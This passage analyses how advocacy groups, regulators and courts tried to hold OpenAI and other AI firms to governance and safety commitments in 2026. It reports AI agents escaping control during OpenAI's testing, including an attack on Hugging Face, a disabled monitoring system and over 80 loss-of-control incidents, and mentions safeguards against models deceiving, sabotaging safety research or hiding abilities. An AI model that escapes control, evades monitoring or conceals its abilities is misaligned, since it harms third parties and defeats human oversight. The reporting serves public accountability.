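Aguilar, the coalition's co-chair, made the claim with the most legal weight. He said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. Proof of this could release Bonta from his promise not to object to the deal, but the coalition did not identify any such fact when it announced the letter. Evidence that executives considered their own wealth, or that Microsoft had a say in choosing directors, is embarrassing, but Bonta's office may already have known about it when it agreed to the deal.

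The request for a valuation was reasonable, though the coalition overstated the case for it. Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, another member of the coalition, wrote in July that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. But Jennings's office had hired an investment bank to study the deal. The public, however, lacks the information to check the result. When the deal closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the full terms of the nonprofit's warrant or of the old profit caps.

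Not for Private Gain had suggested a good way to do this calculation. A valuer would use the financial projections that OpenAI shows investors to estimate what the nonprofit's old stake and its right to profits above the caps would have been worth. The 26% stake and the warrant should be worth at least as much.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that, if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's share of the company fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth some $190 billion. That is $60 billion more than at closing, but the increase does not settle the matter. The rights the nonprofit gave up would have gained value too, and probably faster, because profits above a cap become more likely as a company grows.

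### The Cerebras contract

EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta again on 26 May, eight days after Musk lost, about a contract for OpenAI to buy computing hardware and infrastructure from Cerebras Systems, a chip company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the contract was worth $20 billion and OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum. Cerebras's filing to go public had revealed that Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, all owned shares in Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had hidden details from his office, and compel OpenAI to produce documents.

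The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which restricts deals between a charity and a business in which one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest. Such a deal is generally allowed if it was fair to the charity and the other directors approved it knowing about the interest.

Section 5233 is an awkward fit for the Cerebras contract. The buyer was presumably OpenAI's business, since the nonprofit has little use for chips, and only two of the four shareholders, Altman and D'Angelo, were directors of the nonprofit. Bonta would probably have a better case under the directors' general duty to protect the charity's assets, because the nonprofit loses money if the company it controls overpays. If OpenAI paid $1 billion too much, the nonprofit's 26% stake would lose about $260 million in value, before tax, while Cerebras's shareholders would gain.

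There is no public evidence that OpenAI overpaid. It needs enormous amounts of computing power and had ordinary business reasons to buy from more than one supplier. The shareholdings are a reason to ask whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the decision and whether directors with no stake in Cerebras checked the price. D'Angelo's shares raise a further concern because he also sat on the SSC. Cerebras earns more when OpenAI trains and runs more models, and the committee may sometimes need to slow that work down.

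Cerebras is one of several companies in which Altman has a stake and with which OpenAI does business. *OpenAI Report Card* put his holdings in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion. Roughly $1.7 billion of that was in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that was in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. The report called these dealings "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the evidence, because a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone exploited it.

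Officials were already looking into Altman's investments. In a letter of 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for documents going back to 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. The committee wrote more than two weeks before the Cerebras letter, so the coalition cannot take credit for the inquiry. Ten state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to examine the issue before OpenAI went public.

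### The planned share offering

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public share offering (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). EyesOnOpenAI responded with a letter asking the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed all the risks of its governance.

Because the SEC does not enforce charity law, the coalition wrote about the danger to investors. Aguilar and Bracy explained that buyers would own part of a company whose controlling charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. A court might one day order OpenAI to give the charity more shares, shrinking everyone else's stake. They added that the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable companies, and OpenAI could be worth as much as $1 trillion.

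It is a little odd for people who want OpenAI to serve its mission to present that mission as a financial risk, but disclosure could help them. Companies selling shares to the public generally have to file their important contracts, so an offering might reveal the agreement that gives the SSC its approval right. The SEC could not strengthen that agreement, however.

Aguilar and Bracy also revealed that Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI. The office had confirmed this in reply to the coalition's public-records request, perhaps as a reason for withholding documents. Aguilar and Bracy did not say what the investigation was about. It might have concerned the restructuring or something else. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were examining OpenAI's record on user safety, data and child protection.

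Not For Private Gain was more concerned about whether the nonprofit would keep its powers after the offering. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit would retain the rights attached to its Class N stock and that the SSC would retain its contractual rights. If the offering required a change that needed the nonprofit's consent, such as a new kind of voting share, the coalition wanted the nonprofit to publish its approval.

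New shares also reduce the nonprofit's ability to protect its directors. If its stake has fallen to 22.3%, the other shareholders need about 86% of the remaining shares to remove a director, compared with about 90% when the deal closed. That figure is still high, but it will keep falling as OpenAI issues more shares or the nonprofit sells its own.

### Twenty commitments after ten months

Three LASST lawyers (Whitmer, Dong and Ben Rashkovich) and two Encode staff members (Calvin and Brian McGrail) wrote Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report. They reviewed the agreements and rated OpenAI on twenty commitments.

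| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the nonprofit's Class N stock; the shared mission; publishing the Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duty to the public; charitable assets kept in California; the nonprofit's approval of major changes; the SSC's place under the nonprofit; its chair's access to the PBC's meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice of certain changes; annual training for directors |
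| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serving only on the nonprofit's board; the annual public report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission first on safety and security; staff and resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |

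The coalition found no confirmed breaches, but it could confirm full compliance with only five commitments. OpenAI could show compliance with four of those by leaving things unchanged, such as its address and a web page. The coalition rated the largest group of commitments "presumed compliant", and OpenAI could be breaking these without anyone outside the company knowing. For example, the coalition assumed that directors had taken their annual training, because nothing suggested otherwise.

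Some of the terms are loosely written, including the commitment on teenagers. OpenAI promised only to continue reducing risks, so it can do this badly without clearly breaking the commitment. It introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teens, while Florida's attorney general sued it, alleging that its measures were inadequate.

#### Does the safety committee use its power?

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is still Kolter's testimony that the SSC formally requested two delays and met no resistance. He also told the court that the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review" on many other occasions, and that this had delayed models too. His wording suggests that the committee normally reviews a model before release, rather than only when something worries it. That would make it a stronger check than the memorandum guarantees.

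Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on this term because of the testimony. That rating may have been generous, since the SSC existed before the restructuring and the coalition did not know when or why the delays occurred. If they occurred before October 2025, they show only what the committee did while the nonprofit still managed the business.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder case because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models and didn't involve a release. The coalition argued that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided it. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by its AI agents weeks earlier but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company later acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on those tests.

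The coalition therefore called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that puts the mission first on safety. Noncompliance is not established, because carelessness by engineers does not prove that any director put money first. It is not known whether the directors or the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. If they did, someone should ask why testing continued. If they did not, the committee was supervising the company without the information it most needed. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

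OpenAI's written safety policy was also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the risk thresholds for releasing models, was 17 months old in September 2026, although OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year. The framework still did not mention that the SSC belongs to the nonprofit or that the committee can stop a release. It also did not set out safeguards for models in the most dangerous category, "critical". OpenAI had planned to add those before any model reached that category, but then decided that its new Astra models might already have critical hacking abilities.

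None of the twenty commitments requires OpenAI to keep this document up to date, so the delay was not a breach. OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met a stricter security standard, and said it would update the framework. But it was still writing the rules for a dangerous model after building it. The Midas Project separately complained that risk assessments for the new models were missing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

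#### Who works for the committee

The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal closed. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone oversaw the PBC full time.

The SSC may still have help, since the memorandum would allow the PBC to lend it safety researchers without announcing it. But testimony by Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests that the nonprofit does not regard oversight as a job for its own staff. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had employees working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit was never meant to do the research itself, but it does have the final say on safety.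 Its part-time directors can hardly question the PBC's researchers if everyone advising them works for the PBC.

This is probably the most serious doubt about OpenAI's compliance and one of the easiest to resolve. OpenAI could say how many people support the committee, who they report to and what access they have to the company's models.

#### Who counts as an independent director

When the coalition published its report, OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that the appointment satisfied the memorandum but called it "the bare minimum" and a likely public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

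That judgment is too harsh on the choice of Christiano. The coalition had asked for someone with expertise in safety as well as philanthropy, and Christiano specializes in AI safety. OpenAI could have met the same requirement with another banker. But the criticism of the numbers is fair, because two directors cannot outvote the nine who also serve the company.

In July OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

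All six sat on the PBC's nine-member board. If any of these ties disqualifies a director, only three were independent and OpenAI was breaking its commitment. If only employees and managers are excluded, eight were independent. The right number is probably somewhere in between. A bank that buys software from OpenAI may have little reason to care about OpenAI's profits, while a company that builds its main product on OpenAI's models has a lot to lose from a delayed release. The PBC's board decides which directors count as independent, and it has not explained how.

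#### The first annual report

Not For Private Gain expected the PBC to publish its first report on its progress toward the mission around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. No report had appeared by September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the October date. The memorandum does not set an exact deadline, so a report a few weeks late might not be a breach.

The memorandum does not specify what the report should contain, so the coalition published its own list. It wanted OpenAI to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" and to quote the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. It asked when the SSC had delayed models, what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack, and whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked how directors handle their duties to two boards and what OpenAI has done to prepare for its stop-and-assist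 commitment.

Even if OpenAI ignores the list, Bonta and Jennings can ask its executives the same questions at their regular meetings, and readers can see at once what the company left out.

#### How fast the nonprofit spends its money

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas such as curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain said these areas fitted the mission and praised some of the people hired to run them, but called the pace slow. A billion dollars is about 0.5% of the nonprofit's stake, while American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year.

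At that rate the nonprofit would spend almost $10 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because a new organisation with few staff would probably waste money if it spent that much. Its wealth is also in shares that are hard to sell before a public offering, and the agreements set no minimum for spending. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, waiting several years to spend the money would be a poor way to help humanity prepare.

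The coalition also worried about who pays for things that benefit the company. In July the press reported that OpenAI had proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI did not say whether its own 5% would come from new shares or from the nonprofit's. If it came from the nonprofit's shares, the nonprofit would bear the whole cost of the gift, while the other shareholders would also benefit from the goodwill it earned.

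### The report card of October 2026

*OpenAI Report Card* appeared a year after the deal. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition probably wrote it, because it quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and the quoted words are almost identical to the coalition's summary of its letter. The report card is written for the public and is much less cautious than Not For Private Gain's report. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

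*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring and has since dissolved four safety teams. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the change in wording to the nonprofit's tax return for 2024, the year before the deal closed. The legal mission did not change, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on this point. *OpenAI Report Card* also spreads the closure of the four teams over roughly two years, so some of them must have closed before the agreement existed. Its claim that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly is stricter than the memorandum's wording.

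These mistakes matter because the groups depend on their credibility. An official who checks the claim about the mission and finds it wrong may pay less attention to the better-supported claims about board members and Cerebras.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta said in September 2026 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing AI models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

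In the complaint, published by the California Department of Justice, Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. He says the company was assuring the public at the same time that it strictly controlled such tests. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

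He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court. It had already promised new safeguards in response to the attack. On the day Bonta sued, it also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments may well improve safety, but the assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation and do not replace the nonprofit's own oversight.

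#### Why Bonta did not rely on the agreement

On its first page, the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Bonta does not mention the memorandum or charity law in his introduction, even though he is suing the charity. The eight lawyers listed below him do not include Lamerdin or Noble, who had written to OpenAI and Musk about charitable assets. This looks like a consumer protection and public safety case that happens to have a nonprofit as one of its defendants. (The unfair competition law does cover business practices that break other laws, so charity law could still come into the case that way.)

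Bonta has good reasons to prefer these laws. The memorandum carries no fines, whereas a court can impose civil penalties for each violation of the unfair competition law. To enforce the mission-first rule, he would have to prove what the directors were thinking about, while a public nuisance claim requires him to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangered the public. He can also ask the judge to order OpenAI to stop that conduct. He could use the same laws against a company that isn't controlled by a charity.

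A drawback of the choice is that if the court makes the nonprofit pay penalties, they will come out of money meant for the charity's mission.

Even so, the lawsuit could produce evidence about the agreement that the groups could not get for themselves. Bonta alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite warnings because it valued growth over safety. If he proves that, and the decision reached the directors, the evidence would support a claim that they broke the mission-first rule. Not For Private Gain had also presumed that OpenAI was keeping its commitment to give the attorneys general timely information at regular meetings, but Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas casts doubt on that. OpenAI could attend every meeting and still resist a subpoena, but that is not the kind of cooperation the agreement seems meant to secure.

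#### Whether the groups influenced the lawsuit

The groups' influence on the case is hard to find. Bonta does not name any of them in his introduction. Not For Private Gain had also argued that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but it relied on OpenAI's technical reports and journalists' work, which Bonta's office could read for itself. The office was publicly investigating the attack by early September, around the time the coalition's report came out. Bonta's office also learned things from OpenAI that the coalition did not know, including the figure of 80 incidents.

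The coalition's letters to Bonta in May were about money, conflicts of interest and the board. The investigation that his office confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI probably began for another reason, since Aguilar and Bracy wrote about it on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Bonta has not publicly granted the new valuation the coalition asked for, and the lawsuit he brought is about something else.

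## What the groups can do where no charity is involved

Most companies that build frontier AI are not controlled by a charity. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) without a nonprofit parent. An attorney general cannot accuse such a company of betraying a charitable purpose, because it never had one. Public-interest groups have instead checked companies' claims to be PBCs, reported suspected breaches of an AI safety law, defended disclosure laws in court and sued for government records.

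### Who can enforce a PBC's public benefit

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. This threshold applies to every PBC, including OpenAI. An advocacy group could probably find a foundation or a few sympathetic investors with $2 million of stock in a listed company. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, it would need investors with $2 billion of stock.

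Winning would be harder than qualifying to sue. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest satisfy their duties unless nobody "of ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved their decision. If such directors cut a model's safety testing from six months to three because a rival was about to release a similar model, a shareholder who thought this reckless would have to show that no sensible person would have approved it.

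Even a shareholder who proved this would probably not win damages from the directors. Delaware law doesn't treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate says otherwise. A company can generally protect its directors from paying damages for lesser breaches.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that nobody had ever held a public benefit corporation to account for neglecting its public benefit, and asked how often shareholders would sue a company for favouring them too much. Most investors are unlikely to bring such a suit. A pension fund or a foundation may be more willing, since either might buy shares partly to protect the company's mission.

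Outsiders would also struggle to find out what a PBC was doing. Delaware requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and nobody outside the company has to check the report.

### How xAI stopped being a PBC

A company can also drop its PBC status. The 2017 version of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* included a section on the votes required for certain changes, but the current version does not. The ordinary rule for amending a certificate therefore applies, and a board needs only a majority of the voting shares unless the certificate requires more.

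Musk's xAI, which incorporated in Nevada in 2023, was a public benefit corporation there. The Decoder reported that its declared aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. State records show that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

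The change did not become widely known until 2025. LASST says it found the change in xAI's corporate filings, and that xAI had told the public and at least one court that it was still a PBC. Anyone could have done this research, because reading a state's corporate records does not require standing. But LASST could only publicise what it found, and could not make xAI restore its status or publish the reports that Nevada would have required.

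LASST concluded that becoming a PBC is not a robust way for an AI company, including OpenAI, to make its systems safe. The xAI case supports that conclusion for a company whose owners can change its legal form whenever they like. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the article that states its mission.

### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

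Anthropic has tried to protect its mission without a charity. Its stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also choose some of the company's directors. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust did not build the business or give it assets, so an attorney general has no charitable wealth to protect.

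The trust's power has limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Anthropic published the registration statement for its share offering in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the statement that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take charge only after enough founders had left. Anthropic warns investors that they may find it hard to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

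No public-interest legal group appears to have challenged Anthropic's offering. The SOC Investment Group, which campaigns among investors, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, to postpone the sale, and later urged caution in a letter to prospective buyers on 10 November 2026. The legal groups' inaction is unsurprising, because their case against OpenAI depended on promises that came with charitable assets, whereas Anthropic's investors bought their shares knowing the terms.

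### Reporting breaches of California's AI safety law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to large AI developers whatever their corporate form. Since January 2026, it has required them to publish and follow a safety framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains.

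Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law. A group that thinks it has found a breach can publish its evidence and ask him to act, much as it could petition him about a charity. The California Legislature also barred developers from using contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from disclosing information to the attorney general or federal authorities, and from retaliating against those who do. These protections could help the whistleblowers whose legal costs LASST's fund pays, who can see test results that a watchdog cannot.

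#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project argued that the company had broken SB 53, the state law that requires a company to follow its own framework. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

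OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

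The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's defence might still succeed in court, because a judge could hesitate to fine a company for adopting one plausible reading of an unclear sentence. But OpenAI wrote the sentence and could have revised the framework before releasing the model. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

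The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding has followed. Forlini reported that The Midas Project also relied on SB 53 in its September complaint about missing risk assessments, including those for the danger of losing control of a model.

#### Narrower promises and an uncovered attack

A law that makes companies keep their safety promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework drops the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It mostly covers models OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models used only internally. On outside testing, it says only that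 OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the new framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the old one is probably less risky, although a misleading statement about either could still cause OpenAI trouble. OpenAI may have planned the new document before The Midas Project complained, since it also had to satisfy the European rules. Either way, a watchdog now has fewer enforceable promises to check.

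SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules also didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI revealed voluntarily, according to The Next Web. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law.

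### Defending disclosure laws in court

Another California law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) explained in an amicus brief, a company must describe its data sources and how much data they contain. It must also disclose whether the data includes personal information, material outside the public domain or synthetic data, which developers generate rather than collect from the real world.

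xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued Bonta on 29 December 2025 to stop him enforcing the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes its three arguments. The most far-reaching is that California is forcing xAI to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and is doing so because of the company's views. xAI also argues that disclosure would destroy trade secrets that are its property, and that the law is unconstitutionally vague. The federal trial court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

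#### How strictly judges should examine the law

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Food companies still have to print ingredients on their packets, so some compelled speech is lawful. The appeal depends largely on which of these tests the judges apply:

- Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, requires the state to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Few laws survive it.
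- Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial public interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, is the easiest for a state to pass. It lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if this reasonably serves a substantial public interest and does not unduly burden speech.

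Accounts differ on which legal test the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, applied. Transformer reported that he used an intermediate test, while according to LASST's brief he relied on the *Zauderer* framework. He denied xAI's request for an injunction either way, but the difference matters for the appeal because LASST wants the Ninth Circuit to confirm that *Zauderer* is the right test.

#### The groups' briefs

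LASST filed its brief on 22 July 2026 with 18 other organisations and ten individuals, most of them law professors. Several of them, including Encode, TechEquity, the Tech Oversight Project, Lessig and Stuart Russell, had taken part in the dispute over OpenAI. They were now supporting Bonta, whom some of them had spent two years petitioning, against a company founded by Musk. Their opposition to a Musk company is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's suspicion that its critics were working for him.

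In its brief, LASST compared the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February, while arguing that it was a trade secret. LASST said that parents may want to know whether a company trained a chatbot on images of child abuse, and that a business may need to check that a model won't expose it to copyright or privacy claims. It also argued that the burden was small, since AI companies already publish similar information about their models and xAI had made a disclosure under AB 2013.

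Other groups filed in support of California around the same time. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued for a relaxed test for laws that help accurate product information circulate. The institute's support is notable because it exists to defend free speech. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief and argued that a few companies were becoming the "gatekeepers of the AI era".

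#### xAI's best argument

xAI's best argument relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit sided with Musk's social network. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. The court held that such reports would reveal a company's opinions on politically charged subjects, so they were not ordinary commercial information.

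AB 2013 requires companies to list their data sources and to explain how the data serves the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned it. California's legislators hoped these summaries would help expose bias. xAI says decisions about bias are editorial judgments.

LASST replied that bias in training data is a technical problem. A traffic model trained only on weekdays, for example, will make bad predictions at weekends. This answers part of xAI's argument, but a company that removes news articles it considers slanted is also making a political judgment. California's stronger argument is that AB 2013 lets xAI describe its choices in general terms and in its own words, whereas the social media law made companies report on categories of content that the state had picked. That difference probably favours California. According to LASST, xAI has also stopped arguing that the summaries are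 controversial or not factual.

LASST's position also has a weak point. It relies heavily on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a law requiring drug manufacturers to report information to a state agency. When LASST filed its brief, the Supreme Court was considering a request to put that decision on hold. LASST said that older Ninth Circuit cases would support the same result.

#### What the appeal could mean for safety laws

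A broad victory for xAI would threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require AI companies to disclose information about safety. Transformer reported that almost any disclosure law could be at risk if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny would still give companies a better chance of delaying new laws. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013.

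Ben Rashkovich, who wrote LASST's brief with an outside lawyer, thought the courts would probably side with California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another organisation behind the brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences would be severe if xAI won.

Even a complete victory for California might not settle whether SB 53 is lawful. The number of datasets a company used is a fact, but a safety framework includes the company's judgment about which catastrophes are likely and how much protection is enough. A company could argue that such judgments are closer to the opinions in *X Corp.* than to an ingredient list. California would probably answer that each company writes its own framework and can say what it believes.

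The Knight Institute listed the case as "Briefing ongoing" in August 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

### Suing for government records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency does not provide them. The person asking doesn't need to show a personal stake. Agencies can withhold some material, such as classified information, companies' trade secrets and certain internal discussions.

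Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over the use of presidential power, tried this route after the White House said it had finalised a framework on 1 August 2026 for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. The White House calls the framework voluntary. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the government had described it only in general terms. That month, the group requested information about the framework's contents, participating companies and legal authority.

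On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, presumably because companies were releasing new models every few months and records that arrived after years of litigation would be of little use. No ruling on that request appears to be public.

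Protect Democracy argues that the government is now choosing which companies can release their products and has no legal authority to do so. The public evidence does not establish this. The government may need little legal authority to offer a framework that companies can ignore without consequences, but calling it "voluntary" is misleading if a company expects to be punished for refusing. The records could help show whether companies were free to refuse, for instance if they include the terms companies accepted or messages about what would happen to those that declined.

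Even when a records request succeeds, the agency may black out whatever a company gave it in confidence, which can include the most useful details. But even a refusal can be informative. When Bonta's office refused EyesOnOpenAI's records request, it confirmed an investigation.

### What each route can achieve

| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
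| Suing a Delaware PBC's directors | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company | Directors to balance profit with the public benefit | No known success |
| Reporting a breach of SB 53 | Anyone can report one, but only the attorney general can seek penalties | A company to publish and follow its own safety framework | No public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Filing an amicus brief | Any group, with the consent of the parties or the court | Nothing directly | No known ruling in *xAI v. Bonta* |
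| Suing for federal records | Anyone who has requested them | An agency to release records that no exemption covers | No known ruling for Protect Democracy |

Records requests are the easiest of these for a group to use, since it can start the case and appeal a loss without anyone's permission. But they apply only to the government, so an AI company has no duty to answer one. SB 53 does apply to the companies, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces it, has powers that the groups lack. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Without the power to issue one, The Midas Project had to build its case from documents that OpenAI chose to publish.

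If Google released a model without completing a safety test that its published framework requires, nobody could sue it for neglecting a public benefit, because it is not a PBC. A watchdog could report the missing test to Bonta, and a group could ask federal agencies for any records they hold about the model. If Google then challenged SB 53 in court, LASST could file a brief defending the law, but none of these steps would stop the release.

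The groups had a better opportunity with OpenAI because the company wanted to close a deal by a deadline, and two attorneys general could have delayed it. Google does not need an attorney general's agreement to release a model or reorganise its AI business, so a group would usually have to wait until the company had done something wrong before challenging it.
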